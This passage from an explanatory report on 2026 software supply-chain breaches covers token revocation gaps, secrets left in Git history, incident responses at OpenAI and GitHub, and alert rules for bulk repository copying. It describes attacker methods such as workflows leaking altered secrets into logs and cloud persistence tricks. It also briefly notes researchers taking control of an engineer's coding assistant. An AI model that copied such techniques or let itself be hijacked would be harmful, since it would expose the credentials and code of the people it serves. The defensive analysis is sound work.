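LiteLLM said afterwards that it was revoking every token for its internal systems and outside services. According to LiteLLM (2026), it has also not signed its releases with a stored key since November. Each signature now relies on a certificate that lasts only minutes, so there is no permanent signing key that a thief could find or staff could forget about.

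### Why revocation is so often incomplete

Grafana Labs noticed the TanStack attack on 11 May, the day it happened, and immediately began replacing its tokens, but it still lost its code. The company's security chief, quoted in Help Net Security's *GitHub, Grafana Labs breaches traced back to TanStack supply chain compromise* (2026), explained that staff had replaced a large number of workflow tokens but missed one, which belonged to a workflow they had wrongly judged to be unaffected. The thieves demanded money for not releasing the code, and Grafana refused to pay.

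If a company has 200 tokens to rotate and its staff have a 99% chance of catching each one, the chance that they miss at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%. At 99.9% it is still 18%.

The list of credentials to revoke is also longer than people expect. Thieves reached GitHub's own code through malware in Nx Console, an editor extension. The malware collected cloud keys, npm tokens, three kinds of GitHub token and the contents of 1Password vaults. Nx Console's maintainers told users to rotate every credential reachable from the infected machine. The attack on Nx Console began with a developer's GitHub command-line token, which was stolen in the TanStack attack.

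People also confuse removing a secret from view with revoking it. In March 2025 GitGuardian, a company that scans code for exposed secrets, warned an employee of the AI developer xAI that his public repository contained a working key. KrebsOnSecurity's *xAI Dev Leaks API Key for Private SpaceX, Tesla LLMs* (2025) reported that the key still worked 59 days later and gave access to at least 60 private or fine-tuned models. The key let its holder query the models but not download their weights. The repository was taken down a few hours after GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team. In July 2025 a US government employee exposed another xAI key in public code. He removed the repository when he learned of the leak, but the key still worked, according to TechRadar's *DOGE employee leaks private xAI API key from sensitive database* (2025).

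A company's public statement that it has rotated all its credentials doesn't prove that the old ones have stopped working. The Ukrainian outlet 24tv.ua, in *Понад 2500 жертв і терабайти таємниць* (2026), reported that TeamPCP had stolen credentials from more than 2,500 organisations in an attack that began in March 2026. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont found that some of the keys still worked nearly five months later, even though victims had announced that they had replaced them. A company can check its own claim by trying each old key and confirming that the service refuses it.

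### How long leaked secrets stay valid

The larger studies suggest that these cases are ordinary. *How Bad Can It Git?*, a 2019 paper by Meli, McNiece and Reaves of North Carolina State University, searched new files on public GitHub for keys over nearly six months. About 6% of the files with secrets were gone within an hour, 12% within a day and 19% after 16 days. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not try the keys, so they measured how long secrets stayed visible and not how long they worked. An owner might have revoked a key but left the string in the file, whereas in the xAI cases the string was removed while the key still worked.

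GitGuardian tests whether some kinds of leaked key still work. In its 2024 report, owners revoked only about 3% of valid secrets within an hour of its warning email, and more than 90% still worked five days later. In 2025 it reported that 70% of the valid secrets it had found in 2022 still worked. The company sells tools for this problem, and its data includes secrets leaked by many students and hobbyists who have little to lose. An AI developer with a security team should do better. But even if it promptly revoked nine out of ten leaked keys, the tenth could keep working for years unless it had an expiry date.

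### The argument for short lifetimes

Short lifetimes are meant to close the usable window when people don't. For this to work, several things have to be true.

1. People often fail to revoke a stolen credential in time. The evidence for this is strong. CrowdSec knew nothing about its theft for almost four months, and LiteLLM forgot a key it had already listed.
2. The thief can't renew the credential. This holds for a plain token, but not for a usable refresh token or a stolen session that can create new tokens.
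3. The thief can't return to the place where he found it. An expired token costs him little if his malware is still on the laptop when the next one arrives.
4. He doesn't use his time to gain more lasting access. A token that can add an SSH key to the account, or change the build pipeline, can give him access that outlives it.
5. He waits longer than the token has left to run.

The main objection to the last condition is that automated thieves act within minutes. Security firms have tested this by planting working cloud keys in public places and recording the first attempt to use them. In 2023 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, put Amazon keys on GitHub and found that a criminal group mining cryptocurrency could find and exploit such keys within five minutes. In 2024 the security firm Clutch ran a similar test across code hosts, package registries, forums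 and other sites. Attackers tried the keys on GitHub within minutes but took hours or days to try those in some less closely watched places.

A short lifetime does little to stop a thief who acts within five minutes. By the formula above, an 8-hour token would still work 99% of the time and a one-hour token 92% of the time. Stopping half of such thefts would require a ten-minute lifetime. Copying doesn't take long either. At CrowdSec, it took nine minutes.

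But these experiments measure the theft of cloud keys from public files on GitHub. Anyone can watch for new files there, so criminals compete to be first, and a thief can make money from a cloud key as soon as he starts mining cryptocurrency with it. When malware takes a token from a laptop, only the thief knows he has it, so he has less reason to hurry. He may also have thousands of others to sort through. The ten-day pause at LiteLLM and the possible ten-day pause at CrowdSec are consistent with this, although two cases can't show what is typical. The thieves at Mistral did hurry, and had its code within about a day of the TanStack attack.

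If short lifetimes became normal, thieves would presumably act faster. Their work would still be harder, because they would have to automate the choice of what to steal and could no longer sell last month's tokens. For an AI developer, a lifetime of hours is worth having as protection against resale and unnoticed thefts, but the developer still needs measures that work in the first five minutes, such as narrow scope and bound credentials.

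### The cost of frequent logins

If a company makes each of its 500 engineers log in every hour, eight times a day, and each login takes 30 seconds, the logins take about 33 hours of work a day, roughly the time of four full-time engineers. One login each morning would take about four hours in total. Engineers probably lose more time to the interruption than to the login itself, particularly when they are tracing a fault.

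Frequent login prompts can also weaken security. Microsoft warns administrators that users who get used to typing their credentials without thinking may type them into a fake prompt. NIST, the US standards agency, suggests in its 2025 guidelines that a two-factor login last no more than 24 hours at its middle level of assurance, which allows one login per working day.

A training run may need to fetch code or data two weeks after an engineer starts it. If her token expires after eight hours, the run stops. She may then put a token with no expiry date into the script, which leaves the company less secure than before. A long job needs its own identity, with credentials that the system renews while the job runs and revokes when it ends.

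A token broker can do something similar for people. It is a company service that holds the long-lived credential and issues short-lived tokens to users and programs that prove who they are. Grafana Labs introduced one in the month after its theft, along with build steps that use short-lived, more tightly scoped tokens. With a broker, an engineer could log in each morning with a hardware key, and her tools would fetch new one-hour tokens in the background until the evening.

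Malware on her laptop could also request tokens from the broker, so the company should bind her session to the device and have the broker refuse unusual requests. The broker is also an attractive target, since a thief who breaks into it can issue tokens for anyone. But it makes responding to an infected laptop much simpler. The security team can end one session at the broker, and every token issued to that laptop stops working within an hour, including any that nobody thought to list.

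## Secrets stored inside repositories

Ending an infected laptop's session doesn't cancel the keys that a thief has already found in the code. Repositories often contain secrets for other systems, such as a cloud account or a customer database. For an AI developer, those systems may hold model weights. A thief who finds a Hugging Face read token in a stolen script can download every private model the token's owner can read.

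### Where the secrets are

Engineers usually put secrets in code because it is the quickest way to get a program working. For example, someone testing a download script may paste in her own token, intending to remove it later, and then commit the file with the token still in it. Secrets also get into settings files, notebooks that store a program's output next to the code, and the configuration of coding assistants.

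| Place | Who can get the secret | What deleting it there achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Current files | Anyone who can read the repository | Hides it from the latest version only |
| Old versions of files | Anyone who can read the repository | Little, because clones keep their own copies |
| Build settings | Anyone who can change what the pipeline runs | Prevents later thefts from there, but a stolen copy still works |
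| Build logs | Anyone who can read the logs | The same |

A thief who can write to the repository can steal the secrets in the build settings by changing the pipeline's instructions, called a workflow, to send them to the thief. Read access alone doesn't reveal these secrets.

A campaign named Gheist did this on a large scale. The security firm Wiz had tracked it since 15 September 2026 and found more than 13,500 branches that the attackers had created from over 850 compromised accounts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Gheist Attackers Stumble in Attempt to Abuse GitHub Tokens*. Each branch contained a workflow that printed the repository's secrets into its own log. GitHub hides a secret in a log only if it appears exactly as stored, so the workflow altered the secrets before printing them. The attackers downloaded the log from GitHub itself, so security teams had no unfamiliar server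 to block, and then deleted the run.

Since 28 July, GitHub has held suspicious workflow runs in public repositories until a collaborator approves them. This stopped every public Gheist run that Wiz examined. The hold doesn't cover private repositories, where Wiz saw the workflows finish (Help Net Security, *Private repos still leak secrets to Gheist, a stolen GitHub token campaign*, 2026). Some of the secrets at risk were production credentials. GitHub can require a person's approval before a job uses such secrets, but in 2025 a company needed the Enterprise plan to do this in private repositories.

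### Why deleting a line leaves the secret in the history

Git records a project as a chain of commits, which are saved changes. Suppose an engineer commits a script containing a cloud key on Monday and deletes the key on Tuesday. Tuesday's commit has the clean script and a reference to Monday's commit, which still has the key. Anyone who makes an ordinary clone gets both commits. Git can also list every removed line, so a thief can search the history with little more effort than the current files.

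Attackers search repository histories for secrets. The GhostAction campaign, which GitGuardian discovered in September 2025, at first took secrets mainly from build settings. Developers confirmed to GitGuardian that the attackers were already using stolen Amazon keys and database credentials. In October 2026, a new version of the workflow also searched each repository's full history for keys to cloud and AI services, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Supply Chain Attack Compromises Tens of Thousands of GitHub Repos*.

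On 8 October the attackers used two maintainers' accounts to push this workflow to 345 repositories, 318 of them within 16 minutes, according to StepSecurity's *Top CI/CD Security Incidents*. Infosecurity Magazine's much higher figure comes from the security firm Socket, which may have counted something broader. StepSecurity's count seems better for that day because it gives the times and the number of repositories for each account.

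A company can rewrite a repository's history to remove the key, but clones and forks made earlier still have it. GitHub may also keep showing the old commit to anyone who knows its identifier until GitHub's support staff remove it. In 2025 the researcher Sharon Brizinov searched for commits that developers had tried to erase from GitHub, and earned about $25,000 in bug bounties for the secrets he found. He published the work with Truffle Security, which sells a secret scanner. Once a key has been in a shared repository, the company should revoke it, after which rewriting the history adds little protection.

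### OpenAI's response in May 2026

Malware from the TanStack attack reached two OpenAI employees' devices and searched code for credentials. OpenAI's 13 May statement describes unauthorised access to a limited subset of the internal repositories those employees could open. The attackers stole some credential material, but OpenAI found no sign that they had used it, reached customer data or altered any software.

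The repositories also contained signing certificates for OpenAI's iOS, macOS and Windows apps, and the statement's Q&A adds Android. Anyone with a certificate's private key can sign malware so that it appears to come from OpenAI. The statement does not make clear whether the thieves copied these keys. OpenAI replaced the certificates as a precaution, which was sensible because a company can rarely prove that malware on an employee's machine did not access a particular file.

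OpenAI isolated the affected machines and accounts, revoked user sessions, and rotated every credential in the affected repositories. It temporarily restricted the workflows that deploy code and hired an outside forensics firm.

OpenAI delayed revoking the Mac certificate because doing so immediately might have made Macs refuse new downloads and first launches of its genuine apps. It gave users until 12 June to install versions signed with a new certificate. In the meantime, it worked with Apple to block the old certificate from being used for new notarizations, in which Apple scans and approves an app. macOS would then refuse a fake app signed with the stolen key unless the user overrode the warning. OpenAI also reviewed past notarizations for anything unexpected and said it would revoke the certificate sooner if it saw misuse. Windows and iOS users did not have to do anything.

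The malware arrived while OpenAI was still rolling out the release delay that would have blocked it. The company was also hardening the credentials in its build pipeline and adding software to check where packages came from.

Delaying the use of new packages protects only against malware that arrives in one, while keeping signing keys out of repositories would have helped however the malware arrived. A company can keep the key in dedicated hardware and have the pipeline send files there to be signed, so malware that copies the code doesn't get the key. A thief who steals the pipeline's login to the signing service could still request signatures, but only until the company revokes that login.

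### The GitHub campaign of November 2026

Between 10 and 12 November 2026, an attacker used thousands of hijacked GitHub accounts to plant a script that stole secrets from build pipelines. Aikido, a security firm that sells secret scanning among other products, named the campaign wfx-loot. The attacker first opened a harmless pull request, titled "docs: dependency audit notes", to test whether a stolen credential gave write access to a repository. If it did, the attacker often added the script, usually inside an existing workflow. The script collected build secrets, cloud keys, SSH keys and tokens for AI services, and copied the project's source code.

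The published figures look contradictory because they count different stages of the attack.

| What was counted | Number | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacked accounts | 4,837 | Aikido |
| Repositories that received the test pull request | 61,764 | Aikido |
| Test pull requests by the morning of 12 November | More than 63,000 | StepSecurity |
| Public repositories with a malicious change on the main branch | 8,093 | SafeDep |
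| Cases in which the script ran | 1,806, later 1,835, later 1,970 | Aikido |

*Хакеры захватили 4837 аккаунтов GitHub и внедрили похититель секретов в тысячи репозиториев* (2026) attributes the count of 8,093 repositories to SafeDep, though it is often quoted alongside figures from Aikido, another security firm. The count covers changes made between 12:46 UTC on 10 November and 04:36 on the 12th, whether or not the script ran. *Атака вышла за пределы GitHub* gives 4,833 accounts, rather than 4,837, and 61,734 tested repositories. Searches a few hours apart could easily differ by that much.

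The later figures are higher because the attack was still going on. Cybernews' *Large-scale attack pushes secret-stealing malware to 65K+ GitHub repos* reports about 66,500 test pull requests and the 1,970 confirmed runs. Dividing 1,970 by 8,093 doesn't give a reliable success rate, since the attacker also used temporary branches that SafeDep didn't search. All the counts are minimums because none includes private repositories, which the attack also affected.

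About one in six test pull requests went to a repository that the hijacked account didn't own. Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* (2026) notes that one stolen token exposes every project its owner can write to.

The attacker usually reversed the malicious change within minutes, then deleted the workflow run and its logs. In one case the change appeared at 14:01 and was gone by 14:05. A company that inspects the current files once a day, at a random time, would have a 0.3% chance of looking during those four minutes. A clean repository today is therefore no evidence that the script didn't run last week.

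Reverting a malicious commit on the main branch adds a new commit but leaves the original in the Git history as evidence, just as deleting a key leaves it in earlier commits. GitHub numbers workflow runs in order, and StepSecurity's *WFX Phantom* advises owners to look for a missing number just after a suspicious commit. A gap means that the script probably ran and that the attacker deleted the record. The test pull request alone shows that the account that opened it is compromised. About 90% of these requests were still open on 12 November.

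Aikido didn't explain how the attacker got the accounts, according to TechRadar. StepSecurity traced 173 of the test pull requests to tokens that GitHub had issued to an app from the hosting company Fly.io, but found no evidence of a breach at Fly.io. In Megalodon, a similar campaign in May, the security firm Hudson Rock matched 331 of 978 affected usernames to computers infected with password-stealing malware, according to The Hacker News (2026).

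Accounts that GhostAction had used in October were about 1,000 times as likely as others to appear in the November campaign. In more than 100 repositories, the November attackers put their script in GhostAction's workflow file, which the owners had left in place for a month. Aikido thinks two different groups were responsible. If so, an account that its owner doesn't clean up properly is likely to be exploited by more than one group.

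### How common leaked secrets are

The largest academic scan is still *How Bad Can It Git?* (2019). Meli and colleagues examined new files on GitHub and a snapshot of about 3.4 million public repositories. To avoid false alarms, they looked only for 15 kinds of key from online services and four kinds of private key, all with distinctive formats. They found 201,642 different keys in more than 100,000 repositories. The true number of exposed secrets must have been higher, because they left out ordinary passwords and keys from most services.

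GitGuardian and GitHub, which both sell secret scanning, have published newer and larger counts. GitGuardian found 23.8 million new secrets on public GitHub in 2024 and about 29 million in 2025, while GitHub reported 39 million for 2024. The gap between the two 2024 figures shows that the totals depend heavily on which strings a scanner recognises and what it counts as one leak, so small changes in them aren't reliable evidence of a trend.

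Private repositories appear to contain secrets more often than public ones. In its 2025 report, GitGuardian found at least one secret in 35% of the private repositories it scanned, compared with 4.6% of public ones. Engineers probably take less care when they think only colleagues will see the code. However, the private sample is not random, because companies normally let a security firm scan their private code only if they are customers or are considering becoming customers.

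In August 2025, malicious versions of Nx, a build tool, stole 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' systems. The attackers later used stolen credentials to make 10,767 private repositories public. According to GitGuardian, these repositories contained another 82,901 secrets, an average of 7.7 each. That is 35 times the number of credentials first stolen, which is why thieves go after code even when they have no use for the software.

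That average is a poor guide to how many keys a thief can use. At 7.7 secrets per repository, the 170 repositories that somebody copied from CrowdSec would have contained about 1,300, but CrowdSec reported only one that worked. A security company may well handle secrets more carefully than most. A few repositories with many secrets can also raise the average a lot, and many of the strings that a scanner finds are expired, duplicated or made up for tests.

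Lasso Security, which sells protection for language models, ran the best-known scan for Hugging Face tokens. In late 2023 it searched Hugging Face and GitHub for them and tested whether they worked. It found 1,681 valid tokens, which gave access to the accounts of 723 organisations, including Meta, Microsoft and Google. Of these tokens, 655 allowed writing as well as reading, so a thief could have altered models that other people download.

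In November 2025, Wiz looked for leaked secrets from the 50 private companies on the *Forbes* AI 50 list. It searched their public code, as well as old commits, deleted forks, build logs and the personal repositories of staff. It confirmed leaks at 65% of the companies with a presence on GitHub. At one unnamed company, a Hugging Face token in a deleted fork gave access to about 1,000 private models. Wiz sells cloud security, including secret scanning, and it chose places that ordinary scanners skip, so the high percentage partly reflects how thoroughly it searched, though a determined thief could search just as thoroughly.

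AI tools may be adding to the problem. In its 2026 report, GitGuardian counted about 1.3 million leaked keys for AI services in 2025, 81% more than in 2024. It also found secrets in 3.2% of public commits that named the coding assistant Claude Code as a co-author, roughly twice the rate for all commits. The assistant may not have caused these leaks, because people may use it more for new projects that need many keys, and they decide what to commit.

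### Scanning, blocking and vaults

A secret scanner searches files and commit history for strings that look like keys. Many services now start their tokens with a fixed prefix, which makes them easy to recognise. For other secrets, the scanner looks for text that seems too random to be normal code. Some scanners also try a suspected key to see whether the service accepts it.

Basak and colleagues at North Carolina State University compared nine scanners in *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (2023). The free tool Gitleaks found the largest share of the real secrets, 88%, but only 46% of its reports were correct. In a codebase with 100 real secrets, it would find 88, miss 12 and raise about 103 false alarms. GitHub's own scanner had the highest share of correct reports, 75%. Scanners have trouble with ordinary passwords such as "spring2026", which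 don't look random, and they can mistake a harmless file fingerprint for a key. Engineers who get too many false alarms may start to ignore real alerts.

Blocking at upload applies the same kind of check before the code host accepts a commit. GitHub, which calls this push protection, turned it on by default for public repositories in 2024, but companies had to pay for it in private ones. Blocking is more useful than a later scan because it keeps the secret out of the shared history. But GitHub blocks only formats that it can recognise reliably, and an engineer can normally override the block by giving a reason. Blocking also doesn't remove secrets that are already in the history, or the copy on the engineer's laptop, where malware can find it.

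A secret vault is a service that stores keys and gives them to approved programs when they run. The code contains only the key's name, so a thief who copies the repository doesn't get a working key. The company can also replace a key in one place and see who requested it.

The program still has to prove its identity to the vault. If it does so with a password in the code, a thief can use that password to get every secret the program is allowed to request. Malware on a computer with vault access can also request the secrets. SANS Internet Storm Center described a 2026 worm that collected secrets from HashiCorp Vault and from employees' 1Password and Bitwarden vaults. In the Gheist campaign, somebody used the affected organisations' cloud credentials to list the contents of Amazon's vault hours after the attackers had cloned private code. Wiz didn't say how that person got the credentials.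 A vault therefore needs narrow permissions too, so that a billing program, for example, can't retrieve the key to the model store.

### Short-lived build identities

Many pipelines don't need a stored cloud key. GitHub recommends replacing such keys with OpenID Connect tokens, the short-lived build identities that TanStack used for publishing. The cloud service checks the repository and workflow named in the token against its list of trusted ones, then gives the job temporary access, so there is no stored key to steal.

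The TanStack attack showed that these identities don't protect against an attacker who controls the job. In the November campaign, the script could exchange a job's identity for access to Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud accounts, then make that access last. On Amazon, it created long-lived keys and changed a role, a set of cloud permissions, so that any Amazon cloud account could use it. On Microsoft's Azure, it configured applications to trust workflows from the compromised repository, so those workflows could still sign in after the owner had replaced every token.

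A company can prevent much of this by limiting the job's permissions. A job that uploads a finished program doesn't need permission to create keys or to change who may use a role. The cloud service should also accept identities only from a protected branch or environment. Wiz found cloud logs showing that workflows on Gheist's own branches had obtained Amazon roles, so the companies involved must have accepted jobs from any branch.

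Restricting access to the main branch would not have been enough in November, because the attacker often changed that branch directly. Bailey (2026) reports in *wfx-loot* that some of the hijacked accounts were bots with permission to skip review. Companies often give bots this permission so that automatic updates don't have to wait for a reviewer. A bot should need a person's approval, as human developers do, to change what a privileged pipeline runs.

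### What to rotate first

After a theft, a company should revoke the thief's access before it replaces the secrets he could read. If he still has a token that can change a workflow, he can steal each new key soon after staff save it in the build settings. Bailey's checklist for the November campaign puts replacing the secrets before revoking the hijacked account's tokens. The opposite order is safer and adds little delay, because an administrator can suspend an account in a minute or two.

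A reasonable sequence is:

1. **Shut down the infected machine.** Otherwise the Shai-Hulud worm may delete the user's files when staff revoke a token. StepSecurity found this again in October 2026, in a package from the company Tensorlake, and advised users to remove the program that watches the token before revoking anything.
2. **Shut out the stolen account.** Staff end its sessions, revoke its tokens, SSH keys and connected apps, and pause the pipelines it could change.
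3. **Cancel keys that can create or reveal other keys.** These include cloud administrator keys and vault logins. Staff should look for new cloud keys and changed trust settings at the same time, because a thief can use a surviving back door to undo the rest of the work.
4. **Replace keys that could harm outsiders or expose weights.** Package publishing tokens, signing keys, customer database passwords and model host tokens belong here.
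5. **Replace everything else in the stolen repositories,** including keys in the history. For a hijacked pipeline, the list is every secret that it could reach, even ones that its workflow file doesn't mention.
6. **Try the old keys** to confirm that the services refuse them.

Within one of these steps, it is often better to start with a key that is quick to replace than with the most dangerous one. Suppose a stolen production database password would cause $100,000 of damage an hour while it still works and takes two hours to replace, while a publishing token would cause $40,000 an hour and takes five minutes. If one person replaces the password first, the expected total damage is about $283,000. If she replaces the token first, it is about $212,000, because the password works for only five minutes longer and the token stops working two hours sooner. In general, staff can minimize damage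 by ranking keys by hourly damage divided by replacement time and replacing the highest first. This rule fails if one key gives access to another, which is why administrator keys and vault logins have their own earlier step.

The first few steps have to be fast. The security company Elastic found that attackers logged in with stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after infection, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review*. That average covers only 27 confirmed cases, so one or two outliers could shift it. Even so, a company that needs an hour to find out who can suspend an account will often be too late.

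Staff can also cancel a key before its replacement is ready, but this causes an outage. If the key can delete the production systems or download unreleased weights, a few hours of outage usually does less harm than leaving the key active. The outage may do more harm if the key is for a signing certificate used on millions of computers, particularly if the company can block the main misuse some other way, as OpenAI did with notarization. The company should decide this in advance for each key, because the engineer on duty overnight may not have the authority to take a product offline.

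## Bulk copying and how to detect it

A company can start replacing keys only once it knows somebody has copied its code. In bulk copying, one account copies far more repositories or model files in a short time than its owner's work requires. Some legitimate work also involves a lot of copying.

| Who is copying | How many repositories | From where | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer setting up a new laptop | Her team's, perhaps 15 | Usually the office or her home | Once every few years |
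| A build system | Sometimes many, but mostly the same ones each day | Known machines | All day |
| A backup program | All of them | One fixed address | On a schedule |
| A thief | As many as the credential opens | Often an address new to the company | Perhaps only once |

A backup program can copy as much as a thief, so volume alone doesn't distinguish them. Copying is more suspicious when an account at an unfamiliar IP address quickly copies many repositories it has never used. To detect this, the company needs a record of who copied what, when and from where.

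### What the platforms record

GitHub records each clone, push and fetch (a download of changes since the last copy) as a Git event. Companies on its Free and Team plans can't see Git events, according to GitHub's guide to its investigation tools. Enterprise customers can, but GitHub's *Exporting audit log activity for your enterprise* says the log keeps them for only seven days, compared with 180 days for other entries, such as a change to someone's permissions. CrowdSec learned of its theft after 117 days, more than three months after a seven-day record of it would have expired.

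An enterprise can keep the events longer by streaming the audit log, which means continuously sending a copy to its own system. GitHub's *Streaming the audit log for your enterprise* presents this partly as a way to protect intellectual property. Streaming is off by default, and GitHub's advice on preparing for an incident warns that two other settings that matter after a theft are also off by default. One adds requests that programs make through the API to the stream, and the other shows the IP address behind each entry.

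| Action | What the customer can see | How long the platform keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Clone or fetch on GitHub | Account, repository and time, on Enterprise plans | 7 days |
| Download of a GitHub repository as a ZIP file | An audit log entry, as of 2025 | 180 days |
| Read through GitHub's API | An entry in the stream, if the enterprise turned this on | The company keeps its own copy |
| Reading files on GitHub's website | Nothing | No record for customers |
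| Download from a Hugging Face repository | Total bytes for each member and the date of the last download | 90 days |
| Download from a Hugging Face storage bucket | An audit log entry | Not stated |

A thief with a stolen browser session can read code page by page on GitHub's website without leaving a trace in the customer's log. GitHub may have its own records that customers can't see. Cybernews reported that Meta worked with GitHub to investigate the theft it suffered. CrowdSec had to ask GitHub's support staff for help.

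Hugging Face's customers see less, although its repositories are where model weights would be stored. Hugging Face's *Audit Logs* describes a log of changes to members, settings and billing, available on the paid Team and Enterprise plans. The listed events don't include model downloads, and the log shows network addresses only in anonymised form. *Download Analytics* explains that administrators can see how many bytes each member has downloaded, but not which repositories or files. If a researcher's account downloads 2 TB in a day, the total doesn't show whether that was a public model or the company's own unreleased one. The figures can also rise for a while as data comes in, so they are poorly suited to triggering alerts. Customers on the most expensive plan, Enterprise Plus, can pay extra for a log of individual requests, according to *Publisher Analytics*, but it is also anonymised.

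Storage buckets, a separate Hugging Face product for holding files, are better in this respect. According to Hugging Face's *Storage Buckets*, the audit log records every download from a bucket, including who accessed what and when. This gives a developer that has to keep private weights on Hugging Face a reason to put them in a bucket, if its tools can load them from there. The developer should first download a test file and check that the download appears in the log, because the published list of audit events, which is a few months older than *Storage Buckets*, doesn't mention buckets.

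### GitHub's own breach in May 2026

GitHub lost about 3,800 internal repositories even though it has access to all of its own logs. The theft began with the credential-stealing version of Nx Console, an extension for Microsoft's code editor that developers had installed 2.2 million times. That version was available for 18 minutes on Microsoft's marketplace and 36 minutes on the Open VSX marketplace, according to ITPro's *GitHub internal repositories exfiltrated via malicious VS Code extension*. It was installed on at least one GitHub employee's device, and the thieves reportedly then used credentials from the device to copy the repositories, as Jacobs described.

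GitHub's *Investigation update* (2026) says the company detected and contained the compromise of the device on Monday 18 May. GitHub removed the malicious extension version, isolated the device, and replaced its most important secrets that day and the next, starting with those that could do the most damage. It said the thieves' figure of about 3,800 repositories was "directionally consistent" with its findings. It had no evidence that the thieves had reached customers' own repositories, but some of its internal repositories contain information from customers, such as excerpts from support conversations. GitHub promised to notify any customers it found had been affected.

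The company did not name the extension at first, but Jeff Cross, the chief executive of Nx, later confirmed that it was Nx's, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *GitHub Breach Traced to Malicious 'Nx Console' VS Code Extension*. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Alert* (2026) advised other organisations to check their logs for unexpected cloning, especially by bot accounts.

On 26 May GitHub announced that it was also replacing the key it uses to sign GitHub Enterprise Server, a version of its software that customers run on their own machines. Administrators had to install the new public key themselves, or later updates would fail. GitHub told them to expect more frequent security updates in the coming months, perhaps because thieves with the source code could search it for flaws.

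TeamPCP wanted at least $50,000 for the code from about 3,800 internal GitHub repositories, or about $13 per repository. Tom's Hardware's *Hacker group hits 3,800 internal GitHub repositories via poisoned developer plugin* points out that large companies often split their systems across thousands of small repositories, so 3,800 repositories doesn't mean 3,800 products. *How GitHub gave every repository a durable owner* (Recachinas, 2026) says GitHub had more than 14,000 repositories of its own, so the thieves took roughly a quarter of them. Fewer than half of the 14,000 had a clear owner before GitHub spent some weeks assigning one to each active repository. When nobody is responsible for a repository, it is hard to judge whether a download is suspicious or which keys to replace after a theft.

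It is still unclear whether the copying itself set off an alarm. GitHub's statement mentions only the device and the extension. GitHub promised a fuller report at the end of its investigation, but it had not added one to its post by the end of August, and none appears to have come out since. ITPro dates the malicious version of the extension to about the day GitHub detected the breach, so the thieves probably finished within a day. At the pace of the CrowdSec theft, about one repository every three seconds, copying 3,800 repositories would take about 3 hours and 20 minutes, or 20 minutes with ten copies running at once.

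### Salesloft in 2025

Salesloft, an American company that makes software for sales teams, had months to catch an intruder in its GitHub account. The intruder had access from March to June 2025, according to an account Salesloft published that September, based on an investigation by the security firm Mandiant. During that time, the intruder downloaded content from several repositories, added a guest user and set up workflows. Salesloft didn't say how the intruder got in. In August, the attackers used tokens stolen from Drift, Salesloft's chatbot product, to take data from hundreds of its customers.

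GitHub detected its breach the day it happened and still lost the code. At Salesloft, even an alert that somebody read the next morning might have prevented most of the damage. The alert wouldn't have needed to measure the copying, because adding an outside user to a company's GitHub account is rare enough to flag by itself. The standard log keeps a record of that event for 180 days. When Mandiant started work in late August, the log went back only to about the beginning of March, and its earliest entries were about to expire. Git events from the spring would have disappeared long before, unless Salesloft had streamed them elsewhere.

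### An alert rule and its false alarms

GitHub's guide to investigating incidents recommends searching the log for large numbers of clones, fetches or API requests, particularly from an unfamiliar account or IP address. A company can automate this search, for example by raising an alert when an account clones more than 20 private repositories within ten minutes and has not used any of them in the past 90 days. GitHub keeps Git events for only seven days, so the company would need to stream the logs to its own storage to check the earlier activity.

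Suppose the company has 1,000 developers, and the rule falsely flags an average of 0.1% of them each workday. That makes one false alarm a day, or about 250 a year. If there is one theft a year and the rule catches it, only one alert in 251 is real. Staff who have looked into 200 harmless alerts may not look closely at the next one.

Now suppose the rule also requires an unfamiliar network address, and that this is true of 2% of the innocent cases. The false alarms fall to five a year, and one alert in six is real. In general, with *N* developers, a false alarm rate of *f* per developer-day, a share *u* of innocent cases that also meet the second condition, and *c* thefts caught per year, the share of alerts that are real is

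*c* / (*c* + 250 × *N* × *f* × *u*).

| Rule and assumptions | False alarms a year | Thefts caught a year | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk copying only | 250 | 1 | 0.4% |
| Unfamiliar address too, 2% of innocent cases | 5 | 1 | 17% |
| Unfamiliar address too, 20% of innocent cases | 50 | 1 | 2% |
| Unfamiliar address too, 2% of innocent cases, and half of thieves use a familiar address | 5 | 0.5 | 9% |

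The rates of 0.1% and 2% are made up for the example. A company can measure its own by running the rule on past logs before anyone has to respond to its alerts. The 2% may well be too low, since an engineer is more likely to clone everything at once when setting up a new laptop, which she may do in a hotel or a new flat.

The calculation also assumes that the thief connects from a new address. But the requests come from a familiar one if malware sends them through the engineer's own laptop, or if the thief controls her coding assistant, as Hacktron's researchers did at OpenAI. The company therefore shouldn't discard the roughly 245 alerts a year from familiar addresses. For each one, it could automatically message the engineer's phone to ask whether she did the copying. Each engineer would get such a message about once every four years, rarely enough that most would read it.

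Build systems and backup programs would set off the rule constantly, so it needs an exception for them. With a blanket exception, a thief who stole one of these programs' tokens could copy repositories without setting off the rule. Because the programs behave more predictably than people, the company can list the repositories and network addresses each one uses and raise an alert at the first request outside that list.

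Normal behaviour also changes, so the limits have to change too. Monthly commits on GitHub rose from 1.4 billion in April 2026 to 2.9 billion by August, according to The Indian Express' *GitHub traces 7-hour outage to critical infrastructure failure*. Coding agents probably account for much of the growth, and an agent may make a fresh clone for every task. A limit that a company set in April could easily produce several times as many false alarms by the end of the year.

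Even a well-tuned rule misses some thefts. Someone who copies a few repositories a day never reaches the threshold. A second rule that counts over a month would catch some of these thefts, but it would also flag engineers who change teams. In a monorepo, a thief needs only one clone, so counting repositories doesn't help, and the company would have to look for new clones from machines it doesn't recognise. The platform has no record if malware copies clones already on an engineer's laptop.

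### Why an alert comes too late for a nine-minute theft

The CrowdSec thief copied 170 repositories in nine minutes, starting at 05:52 UTC. That was 07:52 in France, so many of the company's staff had probably not started work. If he copied the repositories one after another at a steady pace, he would have passed a threshold of 20 after about a minute. The number he copied after that would have depended on how quickly something cut him off.

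| Response | Time from the first copy | Repositories lost |
|---|---|---|
| The host refuses further copies at the threshold | 1 minute | 20 |
| A company program revokes the token 2 minutes later | 3 minutes | 58 |
| A person revokes it 5 minutes after the threshold | 6 minutes | 114 |
| A person revokes it 15 minutes after the threshold | The thief has finished | 170 |

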